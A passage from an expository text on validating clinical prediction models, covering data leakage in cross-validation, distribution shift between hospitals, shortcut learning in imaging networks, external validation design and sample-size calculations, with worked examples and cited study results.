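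*Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection* (Demircioğlu, 2021) compared selecting measurements before cross-validation, which is incorrect, with selecting them within it on ten public radiomics datasets. Selecting them beforehand raised the best AUROC on every dataset, by between 0.02 and 0.15. The largest difference was in a set of 100 prostate cancer scans with 7,105 measurements each, where the AUROC was 1.00 with the incorrect method and 0.85 with the correct one. The bias tended to be larger when there were more measurements per patient.

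The rule is to redo every data-dependent step within each training part, and only then apply it to the fold set aside. That includes imputation (filling in missing values with estimates). Imputation often ignores the outcome, so doing it too early probably does less damage than choosing predictors too early. Demircioğlu's experiment can't show how much damage early imputation does, because imputation came before splitting in both versions. Oversampling, which adds copies or near-copies of patients with a rare outcome, also has to stay inside the training part, as *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* states in its title. Otherwise a copy of a test patient may end up in the training data.

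Tuning causes a less obvious form of the same problem. Developers often try hundreds of settings, keep the one with the best cross-validated result and report that result. But the winner is partly the setting that was luckiest on those folds. The remedy is nested cross-validation, in which the developers run a second cross-validation inside each training part to choose the settings, and use the outer fold only for testing. Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, tested this on 32 datasets, keeping half of each back to find out how the models really performed. The average AUROCs for ten folds were:

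| Method | Estimated | On the half kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cross-validation | 0.763 | 0.662 |
| Nested cross-validation | 0.667 | 0.662 |
| Cross-validation plus a single held-out set | 0.648 | 0.653 |

The single held-out set also removed the bias, which is the best argument for random splits. But its results varied more, and nested cross-validation avoids the same bias without setting patients aside, although it requires building several times as many models. On 110 non-radiomics datasets, which had more records than measurements, simple cross-validation overestimated performance by less than 0.01 on average. A developer with thousands of patients and twenty predictors can worry much less about tuning than one with 150 scans.

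### Information from after the prediction

Hospital databases contain a lot of information that was not yet available when the prediction was due. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used data from 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital to build models that predicted death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone. The AUROC was above 0.97. Codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. Staff assign diagnosis codes for billing and finalise them only after the patient has left or died, so the models were largely predicting death from codes that already reflected it. Of 92 published models that predicted events within an admission from this database or its predecessor, 37 used such codes, despite warnings against this in the documentation of both databases.

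Ramadan and colleagues tested on the latest admissions and excluded any patient who also appeared in the training data. This did not remove the leak, because the test patients' records also contained information that would not have been available at the time of prediction. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) criticise a model of high blood pressure for leakage even though its developers had tested it on the following year's patients.

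Developers should fix the moment of prediction in advance and use only the data the system had stored in each patient's record by then. Ramadan and colleagues recommend going by storage time because other timestamps can mislead. Coders add some information later, even the flag that marks a condition as present on admission. Diagnoses from earlier admissions are usually safe to use. The right moment depends on the decision the model supports. *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, a 2026 review of models for a heart-valve procedure, points out that complications during the procedure are legitimate predictors for planning care afterwards but useless for deciding whether to operate.

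Hindsight can also enter through the choice of patients. Suppose researchers take people who had a heart attack, look up their records from six months earlier, and build a model that distinguishes them from healthy people. The model seems to predict heart attacks six months ahead, but a doctor seeing a patient today doesn't know whether a heart attack is coming, let alone when. *Temporal bias in case-control design* explains that if risk is elevated throughout the year before a heart attack, the model will flag many patients at the wrong time. Cross-validation can't detect this because the patients in every fold were chosen the same way.

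To avoid it, researchers define an index date that a doctor could recognise at the time, such as an admission or a sixty-fifth birthday. They include everyone who qualifies on that date, take predictors only from before it and count outcomes in a fixed period after it. *External validation of existing dementia prediction models on observational health data* uses this design and lists the index date among the details that researchers must report before others can test their published model.

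### What every fold has in common

Even with all these mistakes corrected, cross-validation on one cohort tests a model only on data from the same hospital, equipment and years as the training data. If the laboratory's readings run high, they run high in every fold, so the error won't lower the score of a model that depends on them. A factor that never varies in the data can't be a predictor, and cross-validation can't show what would happen if it changed.

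The best-known demonstration comes from Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, which *Science* published in January 2024. They used five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with 1,513 patients who had results after four weeks. One trial was of teenagers, one of older adults, one of adults in a first episode and two of adults with chronic illness. The model had 217 predictors, including symptom ratings, psychiatric history and blood tests, and predicted whether a patient's symptoms would be in remission at four weeks. Chekroud and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which chance is 0.50:

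| Test | Average | Range | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients used to build the model | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Built on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Built on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Cross-validation performed fairly well here. The apparent accuracy was 0.18 higher than the accuracy in other trials, and cross-validation removed 0.12 of that difference by exposing the overfitting. The abstract's claim that the models had high accuracy within their own trial holds only for the first row. Still, a developer with a single trial would have expected an accuracy of 0.60 and got 0.54 in other trials, which is barely better than chance.

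Chekroud and colleagues suggest three explanations: the patients differed too much between trials, the data lacked the right predictors, or outcomes depended on details of each trial, such as how it recruited. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, reply that the model had too many useless predictors. They pooled 18 trials from the same archive and drew training and test patients at random from the pool, so that differences between trials could not explain a poor result. With 33 predictors, the same type of model had a balanced accuracy of 0.58. Adding 184 columns of random numbers lowered it to 0.54, the same as in the *Science* study. A combination of five models using the 33 predictors reached 0.68 on three further trials that were not used to build it.

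This reply shows that a model can predict remission in new trials, though not very accurately. Hieronymus and colleagues picked the 33 predictors partly because they had done well in preliminary analyses, which may have leaked some information, but that is less likely to explain the result on the three further trials. The reply doesn't fully explain the drop from 0.60 to 0.54, since the models in the *Science* study had the same 217 predictors inside and outside their own trials. Tuning may account for some of the drop. Chekroud and colleagues chose the best of 400 settings on the same folds that gave them the 0.60, so that figure was probably too high. It is therefore uncertain how much of the drop came from real differences between the trials.

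Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, avoided this problem by using nested cross-validation and doing all imputation inside the folds. They trained one model to predict remission at three months on 594 people with established schizophrenia and another on 323 people in a first episode of psychosis, then tested each on the other group. Remission was much more common in the second group (68%) than in the first (31%). The first model's balanced accuracy fell from 69.0% in cross-validation to 63.5% in the other group, while the second's rose from 62.4% to 65.7%. The predicted risks were less reliable, differing from the observed rates by 16 to 18 percentage points on average. Both models carried over to the other group, but cross-validation within either group could not have shown that one would get worse and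 the other better.

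## Why a model's accuracy changes from one hospital to another

A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital because the patients are different, because the outcome is more or less common, or because patients with the same predictor values have a different risk. Researchers use the term distribution shift for any difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later applied to. The kind of shift determines whether the AUROC, the calibration, or both get worse.

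### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let X stand for a patient's predictors and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the share of patients with each combination of the two. It factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(X) is the case mix, as far as the predictors capture it. P(Y|X) is the risk that the model tries to estimate for patients with given predictor values. P(Y) is the incidence of the outcome, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of predictor values among patients with and without the outcome.

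In a change of case mix, the distribution of patient characteristics, P(X), changes, but the risk for patients with given characteristics, P(Y|X), stays the same. Suppose a model correctly gives younger patients a risk of 5% and older patients a risk of 20%. At a hospital where half the patients are older, its AUROC is 0.67. At a hospital where 90% are older, it is 0.54, because most pairs of patients now have the same predicted risk. Calibration is perfect at both hospitals, and the model correctly predicts the higher incidence at the second. Calibration only carries over like this if the model is right for every kind of patient. If its errors for two groups happen to cancel out at one hospital, they will no longer do so at a hospital with more of one group.

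When only the incidence of a condition changes, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same. The AUROC depends only on P(X|Y), so it stays the same while calibration gets worse, as with the invented infection model at Hospital B. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* provides a possible real example, in lung inflammation after radiotherapy. One model's AUROC was 0.71 in development and 0.72 in 100 patients elsewhere, where the condition was less common. The calibration slope was near 1, but the intercept was −1.04, so the actual odds were about a third of the predicted odds. The external AUROC is uncertain because it is based on only 25 cases.

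The third possibility is that P(Y|X) changes, which can worsen both discrimination and calibration. Treatment may be better at one hospital, or its patients may differ in something the model doesn't include. In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) built a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg veins and tested it on three other groups of patients. In one group, the predicted log-odds had almost the same average and spread as in the development data, but 16% of patients had a clot, compared with 22% in development. Patients with the same recorded characteristics therefore had a lower risk in that group.

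Machine-learning researchers call these three changes covariate shift, target shift and concept shift. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) use these terms in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*.

In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) argues that the type of model indicates whether its AUROC or its calibration should change between hospitals. A prognostic model usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol. Hospitals differ in how common those causes are among their patients, so the AUROC should change and calibration should stay the same. A diagnostic model predicts a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms. Hospitals differ in how many patients have the disease, so calibration should change and the AUROC should stay the same.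 If neither changes, the hospitals were probably too similar to test the model properly.

The evidence for this rule is limited. Across 1,170 external validations of cardiovascular models, the variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and van Amsterdam had no calibration figures to compare. The rule also has clear exceptions. EuroSCORE and the pneumonitis model are prognostic, yet their AUROCs held up while their calibration failed. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe diagnostic models for ovarian cancer whose AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at oncology centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at other hospitals. The rule is mathematically correct for pure shifts, but hospitals usually differ in several ways at once.

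### How the AUROC can fall when the model is exactly right

The example with two age groups has a general version. Suppose the outcome is rare and the model gives every patient the correct risk.

1. Let L be a patient's log-odds of the outcome. Across the cohort, L follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s.
2. Nearly all patients escape a rare outcome, so L has almost the same distribution among patients without it.
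3. For a rare outcome, the risk is close to the odds, e^L. Among patients with the outcome, the density of L is therefore proportional to the normal density times e^L. Completing the square gives −(L − m)²/2s² + L = −(L − m − s²)²/2s² + constant. This is again a normal distribution with standard deviation s, but its mean is m + s².
4. Take one random patient with the outcome and one without. The difference between their log-odds is normal, with mean s² and standard deviation s√2.
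5. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive. With Φ for the cumulative standard normal distribution:

AUROC ≈ Φ(s² / s√2) = Φ(s/√2)

Let s be the standard deviation of the patients' log-odds of the outcome, and suppose a typical patient's risk is 2%. When s is 1.0, about two-thirds of patients have risks between 0.7% and 5.3%, and the AUROC is 0.76. When s is 0.6, about two-thirds have risks between 1.1% and 3.6%, and the AUROC is 0.66. The model predicts every patient's true risk in both cohorts, but the patients in the second are harder to rank because their risks are more alike.

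Austin and Steyerberg (2012) derived a closely related expression in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* applies the formula in reverse, using published AUROCs to estimate how much patients' risks vary. The formula is less exact for common outcomes, but a wider spread of risk still tends to mean a higher AUROC. A hospital that admits only patients within a narrow range of severity will therefore probably see a lower AUROC than the developers reported, even if the model needs no correction.

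### The 104 cardiovascular models

*Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, by Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), shows how much of a fall in AUROC comes from case mix. It reports 158 validations of 104 published models on patients from clinical trials. The models covered heart failure, acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and unstable angina) and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. The median AUROC was 0.76 in development and 0.64 in the trials.

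They also calculated what each model's AUROC would have been in the trial if its predicted risks had been exactly right. This calculation uses the spread of predicted risks among the trial's patients, but not the patients' outcomes. The median was 0.68. The drop from 0.76 to 0.68 reflects patients who were more alike, and corresponds to s falling from 1.0 to about 0.66 in the formula. The further drop from 0.68 to 0.64 reflects errors in the models.

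Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of the total fall to case mix. Calculating the share from the medians would give two-thirds, but the medians do not all come from the same set of validations. Van Calster and colleagues cite the same study and put the share at one third, apparently because they counted the drop from 0.68 to 0.64 as the effect of case mix. The share also varied by condition. For acute coronary syndrome, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and a perfect model would have scored 0.71, so case mix accounted for most of the fall.

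Models did better on patients similar to those they were developed on. Clinical experts, who did not know the models' original AUROCs, judged whether each trial's patients differed from the development patients in any clinically important way. The median AUROC was 0.67 for trials with similar patients and 0.62 for trials whose patients differed.

Calibration was poor too. The median slope was 0.64, so the predictions were too extreme. A slope below 1 also lowers the AUROC. With a slope of b, the formula becomes Φ(bs/√2), which gives an AUROC of 0.62 for these medians, close to the observed 0.64. In 91% of the 132 validations with enough data, using the model was worse than treating everyone or no one at some threshold between half and twice the incidence. This test is harsh because a model fails it by doing badly at just one threshold. At a threshold equal to the incidence, only 8% did worse.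 Trials tend to enrol a narrower range of patients than doctors see in ordinary practice, so the AUROC may fall less in everyday use.

Sometimes case mix explains little of the change in accuracy. Azam and Singh (2025), in *When Validation Fails*, predicted each intensive-care patient's average systolic blood pressure from 16 predictors available in two databases. The model explained 21% of the variation at the hospital where they built it, but in the second database it did worse than predicting the same average for everyone. They then gave more weight to development patients who resembled the new ones, which should correct for a difference in case mix alone, but this didn't help. The test had only 1,060 patients, but the result suggests that the relation between predictors and outcome differed between the two databases.

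### When the same predictor means something different

P(Y|X) can change even if the patients and their illnesses are identical, because X is what the hospital recorded. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the log-odds for each unit of some substance in the blood. If a hospital's assay reads one unit higher than the developers' assay, every patient's predicted odds will be 65% higher. The AUROC will be unaffected because the patients' ranking stays the same. If the hospital uses both assays, the ranking will also get worse, since only some patients' predicted odds will be raised.

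Predictors that depend on judgement vary with the person judging. Van Calster and colleagues collected several examples:

- The Wells score estimates the chance of a blood clot in the lungs. One item asks whether another diagnosis is less likely. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, doctors scored only 0.50 on this item.
- Eight radiologists rated the same 100 liver scans for the risk that a cancer had invaded small blood vessels. The AUROC of their ratings ranged from 0.60 to 0.74.
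- Forty clinicians recorded whether women with an ovarian tumour were using hormonal therapy. The share recorded as users ranged from roughly 0% to 20%, partly because some clinicians asked more thoroughly and partly because they disagreed about what counted.

Hospitals can also differ in how they define and detect outcomes. Across 27 studies of models that predict delirium, researchers used about ten ways of detecting it, and the incidence varied widely. Definitions of sepsis differ between hospitals too.

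A model can perform worse at a hospital that measures more carefully. A model built on noisy blood-pressure readings learns to give them little weight. At a hospital that measures blood pressure precisely, the readings should get more weight than the model gives them, so the predicted risks will be too close to the average.

### What doctors order, and when

A blood test is informative even before the result comes back, because a doctor had a reason to order it. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of laboratory tests associated with mortality. For 68% of them, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did. A model can use such patterns, but they depend on each hospital's staffing, protocols and habits.

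Pike (2026) measured how well these patterns transfer in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*. The models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours in intensive care. Pike built them on 7,762 patients at one hospital and tested them on 21,682 later patients there and on 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals. The simplest version used mainly the latest measurements. The second added trends over time, and the third added how often and when staff had taken each measurement. The AUROCs were:

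| Predictors | Same hospital, later patients | 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Latest values and trends | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Latest values, trends and observation patterns | 0.876 | 0.818 |

The trends improved the predictions at every hospital. The observation patterns helped a little at the original hospital and made no clear difference elsewhere. When Pike weighted every hospital equally, the observation patterns made the predictions slightly worse on log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes.

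The patterns also made the models more sensitive to missing recent data. Pike deleted every measurement from the last 12 hours and compared this with deleting the same number at random. Losing the recent data harmed the version with observation patterns over four times as much as the version with only values and trends. Retraining on similarly thinned records restored the patterns' advantage, but made the model worse on complete records.

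Jeanselme and colleagues argue against leaving observation patterns out of a model. They trained models on intensive-care patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on patients admitted at weekends, when doctors order tests differently. Models that ignored the patterns did not transfer better, and the best model learned to predict both survival and the next tests. However, most differences between methods were small compared with their margins of error, and going from weekdays to weekends at one hospital is a much smaller change than going to another hospital.

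When Pike trained models on the multi-hospital data, observation patterns improved predictions both at hospitals left out of training and at the original single hospital. This remained true when Pike cut the training data to 7,762 patients, so the benefit did not come from having more patients. The variety of hospitals is a plausible explanation, although the two databases differ in other ways too.

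### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning means that a model relies on something that correlates with the outcome in the development data but has no lasting connection to the disease. The classic demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained an older type of image-recognition network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1% did.

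The network was trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from both places combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The AUROC was also much lower when each original place was tested separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Much of the network's apparent performance came from telling the two places apart. Ranking all Mount Sinai images above all NIH images gives an AUROC of 0.861, and a separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of these images.

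Zech and colleagues confirmed the explanation by resampling the images from the original two hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common in the images from both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the original two. When pneumonia was nine times as common in one as in the other, the network improved on images from those hospitals, without a matching improvement in Indiana. The Indiana figure of 0.815 is imprecise because it rests on only 39 pneumonia images, but even the top of its confidence interval (0.885) is well below the 0.931 for the original two hospitals. Cross-validation on the pooled images from those two hospitals would not have revealed this drop.

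The hip-fracture study by Badgeley and colleagues looked for shortcuts in finer detail. They trained a network on 17,587 hip X-rays and tested it on sets in which patients with and without a fracture were increasingly alike:

| Test set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.78 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables, such as the scanner and the urgency of the order | 0.52 |

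Once the patients were alike in all these ways, the network predicted fractures no better than chance. The images contained information it could have used as a shortcut. From the images, a network could identify the scanner model almost perfectly and could often tell whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, better than the image did.

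Some of the drop is to be expected. Older people who have just fallen are more likely to have a broken hip, and matching removes this legitimate information along with the shortcuts. It also makes the patients more alike, which lowers the AUROC of even a perfect model. But a network that detected the fracture itself should still have scored above 0.52.

Later work shows that shortcuts are common but avoidable. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on another team's hip-fracture network. Its AUROC stayed at 0.99 after matching, although they had fewer variables to match on. The problem recurred in covid-19 models. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes that chest X-ray algorithms often performed poorly on data from new sources, and that developers who relied on internal validation often overlooked this.

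Adding hospitals to the development data can help a model work elsewhere, but it can also introduce a shortcut. Zech's network learned one from the pooled data of two hospitals, because pneumonia was nearly thirty times as common at one as at the other and recognising the hospital was almost enough to predict the diagnosis. Training on about 200 hospitals, by contrast, seems to have helped Pike's models. With that many, a model gains less from recognising any one hospital and more from patterns that hold at most of them.

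## How an external validation study is done

As a worked example of external validation, Riley and colleagues tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The development data came from 2,188 patients in the western United States, and the test used the other 38,642 patients from the same clinical trial. Anyone can repeat the validation because Riley and colleagues printed the whole model and used public data.

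### From protocol to result

The protocol starts with the model's intended use: who will consult it, about which patients, when and for what decision. The heart attack example omits this step because it is only a demonstration, so it can't show whether the model would be useful anywhere today. The trial's results appeared in 1993, and treatment has changed since.

Testers next obtain the complete model and freeze it. For a logistic regression they need the intercept and every coefficient, which together give a patient's log-odds, L. Then:

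risk = e^L / (1 + e^L)

For a 70-year-old man with ST elevation (a sign of a blocked artery) in four leads of his electrocardiogram and none of the model's other warning signs, the log-odds are −3.48, so his risk of dying is 3.0%. A rapid heartbeat would add 0.65 to the log-odds and raise the risk to 5.6%. Without the intercept, a tester could rank patients but couldn't calculate anyone's risk. Similarly, for a survival model, which predicts whether an event happens by a certain time, testers need the share of reference patients who are still free of the event at that time. If a machine-learning model exists only as software or on the developer's server, testers should record the version and make sure it stays the same until the study ends.

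The cohort has to resemble the patients for whom doctors would use the model. Existing records are cheap, but they may lack some predictors or come from an unusual group. UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, enrolled only people aged 40 to 69, so a test on its data does not show how well a model works for people outside that age range. Collecting new data avoids many of these problems but takes more time and money.

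The testers also specify when the prediction is made and how the outcome is defined. Whoever decides whether a patient had the outcome should not know the predictor values, and the predictors should not be part of the outcome's definition. Other events can prevent the outcome from occurring. For example, some patients die before they would have needed a second hip replacement, and if testers treat them as lost to follow-up, the observed risk of a second replacement will be too high.

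Missing predictor values should be handled in the study as they would be in practice. If the developers specified a method, the testers should use it. Most developers did not, so testers may have to compare several plausible methods, and Riley and colleagues call the question unresolved. Using the patient's outcome to fill in a missing blood test would not mimic practice, because nobody knows the outcome when the model runs.

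Finally, the testers run the model on every patient by computer code and report discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness, with confidence intervals. For the heart attack model and for the breast cancer recurrence model that Riley and colleagues also tested, the results were:

| | Heart attack model | Breast cancer model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (with the outcome) | 38,642 (2,716) | 686 (299) |
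| AUROC | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.71 (0.65–0.76) |
| Calibration slope | 0.72 (0.70–0.75) | 1.10 (0.88–1.33) |
| O:E ratio | 1.01 (1.01–1.02) | 1.27 (1.22–1.32) |
| Thresholds at which the model is better than treating everyone or no one | Up to 44% | 38% to 79% |

The breast cancer validation had only 686 patients, so the model's calibration slope could be above or below the ideal value of 1. The published intervals for the O:E ratio look too narrow. For example, the heart attack model's calibration intercept was 0.019, with an interval from −0.026 to 0.064. This interval includes the ideal value of 0, so the interval for the O:E ratio should include 1.

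The last row matters most to a doctor. If doctors would treat anyone with a 20% risk of recurrence, using the breast cancer model has no benefit over treating everyone. Testers should also compare a new model with whatever doctors already use, on the same patients. Collins and colleagues cite such a comparison between QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, in which NICE Framingham had no net benefit at the treatment thresholds of the time.

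### What each design can show

Testers choose which patients to study and, separately, whether to use old records or live data. A study at another hospital, for example, can use either.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Later patients, same hospital | Whether the model still works there | Whether it works with other equipment and habits |
| Another hospital | Whether it works with that hospital's patients, equipment and habits | How it will do at the next hospital |
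| Another type of care | Whether doctors can extend its use, for example from adults to children | Whether it works in its original use |
| Retrospective records | Accuracy on many patients, quickly | Whether the same data reach the model in time on a live system |
| Silent evaluation | Accuracy on live data, and technical faults | Whether clinicians would act on the output and patients would benefit |

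A test on later patients is most useful for a finished model. Collins and colleagues advise against splitting the data by period while building one. A model built on the older records may be out of date from the start, and one built on the newer records can be tested only on patients from the past.

In a silent evaluation, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, the model runs on live patients but clinicians don't see its output. *The silent trial* reports on a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all changed. After corrections, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two independent silent datasets. Those two datasets are the proper test of the corrected model, since the team had used the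 first results to repair it. A test on archived images can easily miss a change in image format.

A silent evaluation should therefore measure more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of models for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, recommends also checking for missing data, delays and types of patients the model does not cover. Hospitals can approve such a study fairly easily because it doesn't affect care. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British National Health Service team describes running its software in shadow mode as a service evaluation, then using the findings to choose settings and prepare safety documents.

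Hiding the output from staff also keeps it from influencing the outcome, as sepsis alerts can. But *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent evaluation cannot show that a model saves staff time, because they don't see its output. The evaluation also has to be done before staff depend on the model, as they did on the sepsis alerts.

### Targeted validation

Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, argue that researchers should test a model only in a population and setting where somebody might use it, and design the study to measure performance there. Their example is T-MACS, a model that estimates the chance of a heart attack in patients who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain. Its developers built it at one hospital in Manchester and tested it at others in the city. That is the right test for use in Manchester, but a hospital in London would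 need a new test. Other researchers tested T-MACS in Australia and New Zealand, and their results are valuable to hospitals there but offer little evidence for British ones.

Many studies fail this standard because researchers used whatever data they had. Sperrin and colleagues cite a review of covid-19 models in which 35 external validations had a high risk of bias because of the patients or data they used.

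The argument also implies that some models need no external validation. If a hospital builds a model for its own patients from a large, representative set of its own records, those records are the closest available match to the intended use, and careful internal validation may be enough. Collins and colleagues agree, and they criticise journals that refuse to publish a new model without an external test, because the rule encourages researchers to find a convenient but irrelevant cohort.

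Often nobody can test a model exactly where it will be used. Hospital B may have too few past patients, so its managers rely on a study from Hospital C. Sperrin and colleagues call the difference between the two settings a validation gap. They recommend describing it and, where possible, giving more weight to the patients at Hospital C who resemble those at Hospital B. Weighting corrects only for differences that the hospitals recorded, and a similar method did not help Azam and Singh with their blood-pressure model. The two settings also always differ in time, because a hospital can use a model only after testing it.

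Sperrin and colleagues write that a model's performance in one population gives little indication of its performance in another. Riley and colleagues say that the more often a model has done well in different settings, the more likely it is to work in untested ones. These views are compatible because a single good result from elsewhere is weak evidence, and many consistent results are stronger. Sperrin and colleagues accept that if T-MACS did about equally well at many British hospitals, untested ones could have some confidence in it. Bad results from elsewhere can also be informative, as the pneumonia network's drop in performance in Indiana was for any hospital thinking of using it.

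### How many patients a study needs

A small validation study can make an accurate model look inaccurate. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 tests of a model that predicts whether patients hospitalised with covid-19 will deteriorate, assuming that its predicted risks were exactly right. Each test had 100 patients, of whom about 43 deteriorated. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated actual risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the tests.

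The simplest calculation is for the O:E ratio. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, use the standard error (SE) of its logarithm, which is about √[(1 − φ)/(nφ)] for n patients and an outcome proportion φ. Solving for n gives:

n = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

Suppose testers expect a ratio of 1 and want a 95% interval from about 0.82 to 1.22. On the log scale this is 0 ± 0.20, so the SE has to be 0.20/1.96 = 0.102. For the invented infection model:

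- Hospital A, with an incidence of 10%, needs 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.102²), or about 860 patients, of whom 86 would get an infection.
- Hospital B, with an incidence of 4%, needs 0.96 / (0.04 × 0.102²), or about 2,300 patients, of whom 92 would get an infection.

If Hospital B does 1,000 such operations a year, a silent evaluation would take more than two years. Large errors show up sooner. The model's O:E ratio at Hospital B was about 0.5, and 1,000 patients would give an interval of 0.37 to 0.68, which is enough to show that the predicted risks are too high. The number of patients needed rises quickly as the interval narrows. At an incidence of 10%, an interval from about 0.905 to 1.105 takes 3,461 patients. The same formula gives an interval of 0.97 to 1.05 for the heart attack model, much wider than the published one.

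For an AUROC of C, the standard error is:

SE(C) = √{C(1 − C) × [1 + (n/2 − 1) × ((1 − C)/(2 − C) + C/(1 + C))] / [n²φ(1 − φ)]}

*A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size when externally validating* (2026) prefers this formula partly because it makes no assumption about how the predicted risks are distributed. If the infection model's AUROC is 0.90, the samples above would be large enough to measure it to within 0.04 at both hospitals.

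The calibration slope usually needs more patients, especially when most predictions are alike. With L for the predicted log-odds and p for the actual risk:

SE(slope) = √{I₁ / [n(I₁I₃ − I₂²)]}

Here I₁, I₂ and I₃ are the averages of p(1 − p), L × p(1 − p) and L² × p(1 − p) across patients. For Debray and colleagues' model of blood clots in the leg veins, these averages are 0.1289, −0.1237 and 0.2784. An interval from 0.9 to 1.1 then requires 2,407 patients, 529 of them with a clot. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) got almost the same number, 2,430, by simulation in *External validation of clinical prediction models*.

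A study has to be large enough for the most demanding measure. For the covid-19 model, the requirements were:

| Measure | Width of the 95% interval | Patients | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.10 | 347 | 149 |
| Standardised net benefit (net benefit / incidence) at a 30% threshold | 0.20 | 407 | 175 |
| O:E ratio | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.30 | 949 | 408 |

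A precise calibration curve can require even more patients, because it has to be right at every level of risk and only a few patients are near each level. When Riley and colleagues repeated their simulation with a larger sample of 949 patients, the curves differed from one another by 5 to 15 percentage points in most places. With 2,137 patients, the differences fell to between 5 and 10 points, which they thought hardly justified the larger sample.

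Researchers used to rely on a rule of thumb for sample size. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes from a large dataset, and concluded that a study needs at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. The lower figure is about right for the O:E ratio of the infection model, where 86 and 92 infections were enough, but it is too low for calibration curves. In the covid-19 example, the curves were still 20 to 25 points apart with 100 patients who had the outcome, and 15 to 20 points apart with 200.

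A weakness of the newer formulas is that testers must guess the performance they are about to measure. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, replace the single guess with a range of plausible values. Testers can then choose a sample size that gives, say, a 90% chance that the interval will be narrow enough. For net benefit, they estimate how much the study would improve the choice between using the model, treating everyone and treating no one, instead of aiming for a narrow interval. In their example, also a covid-19 model, this required considerably fewer patients than measuring calibration precisely. This approach makes sense if a hospital only has to decide whether to use a model at one threshold. If doctors will tell patients their individual risks, the study still has to measure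 calibration well.

### Errors that void a study

Refitting the model to the test patients before testing it invalidates the result, however many patients there are. If testers at Hospital B first adjust the infection model's intercept to their own patients, the number of predicted infections will match the number observed, so the O:E ratio will be 1 instead of 0.5. Adjusting the model may well be a good idea, but the adjusted version then needs a test on other patients.

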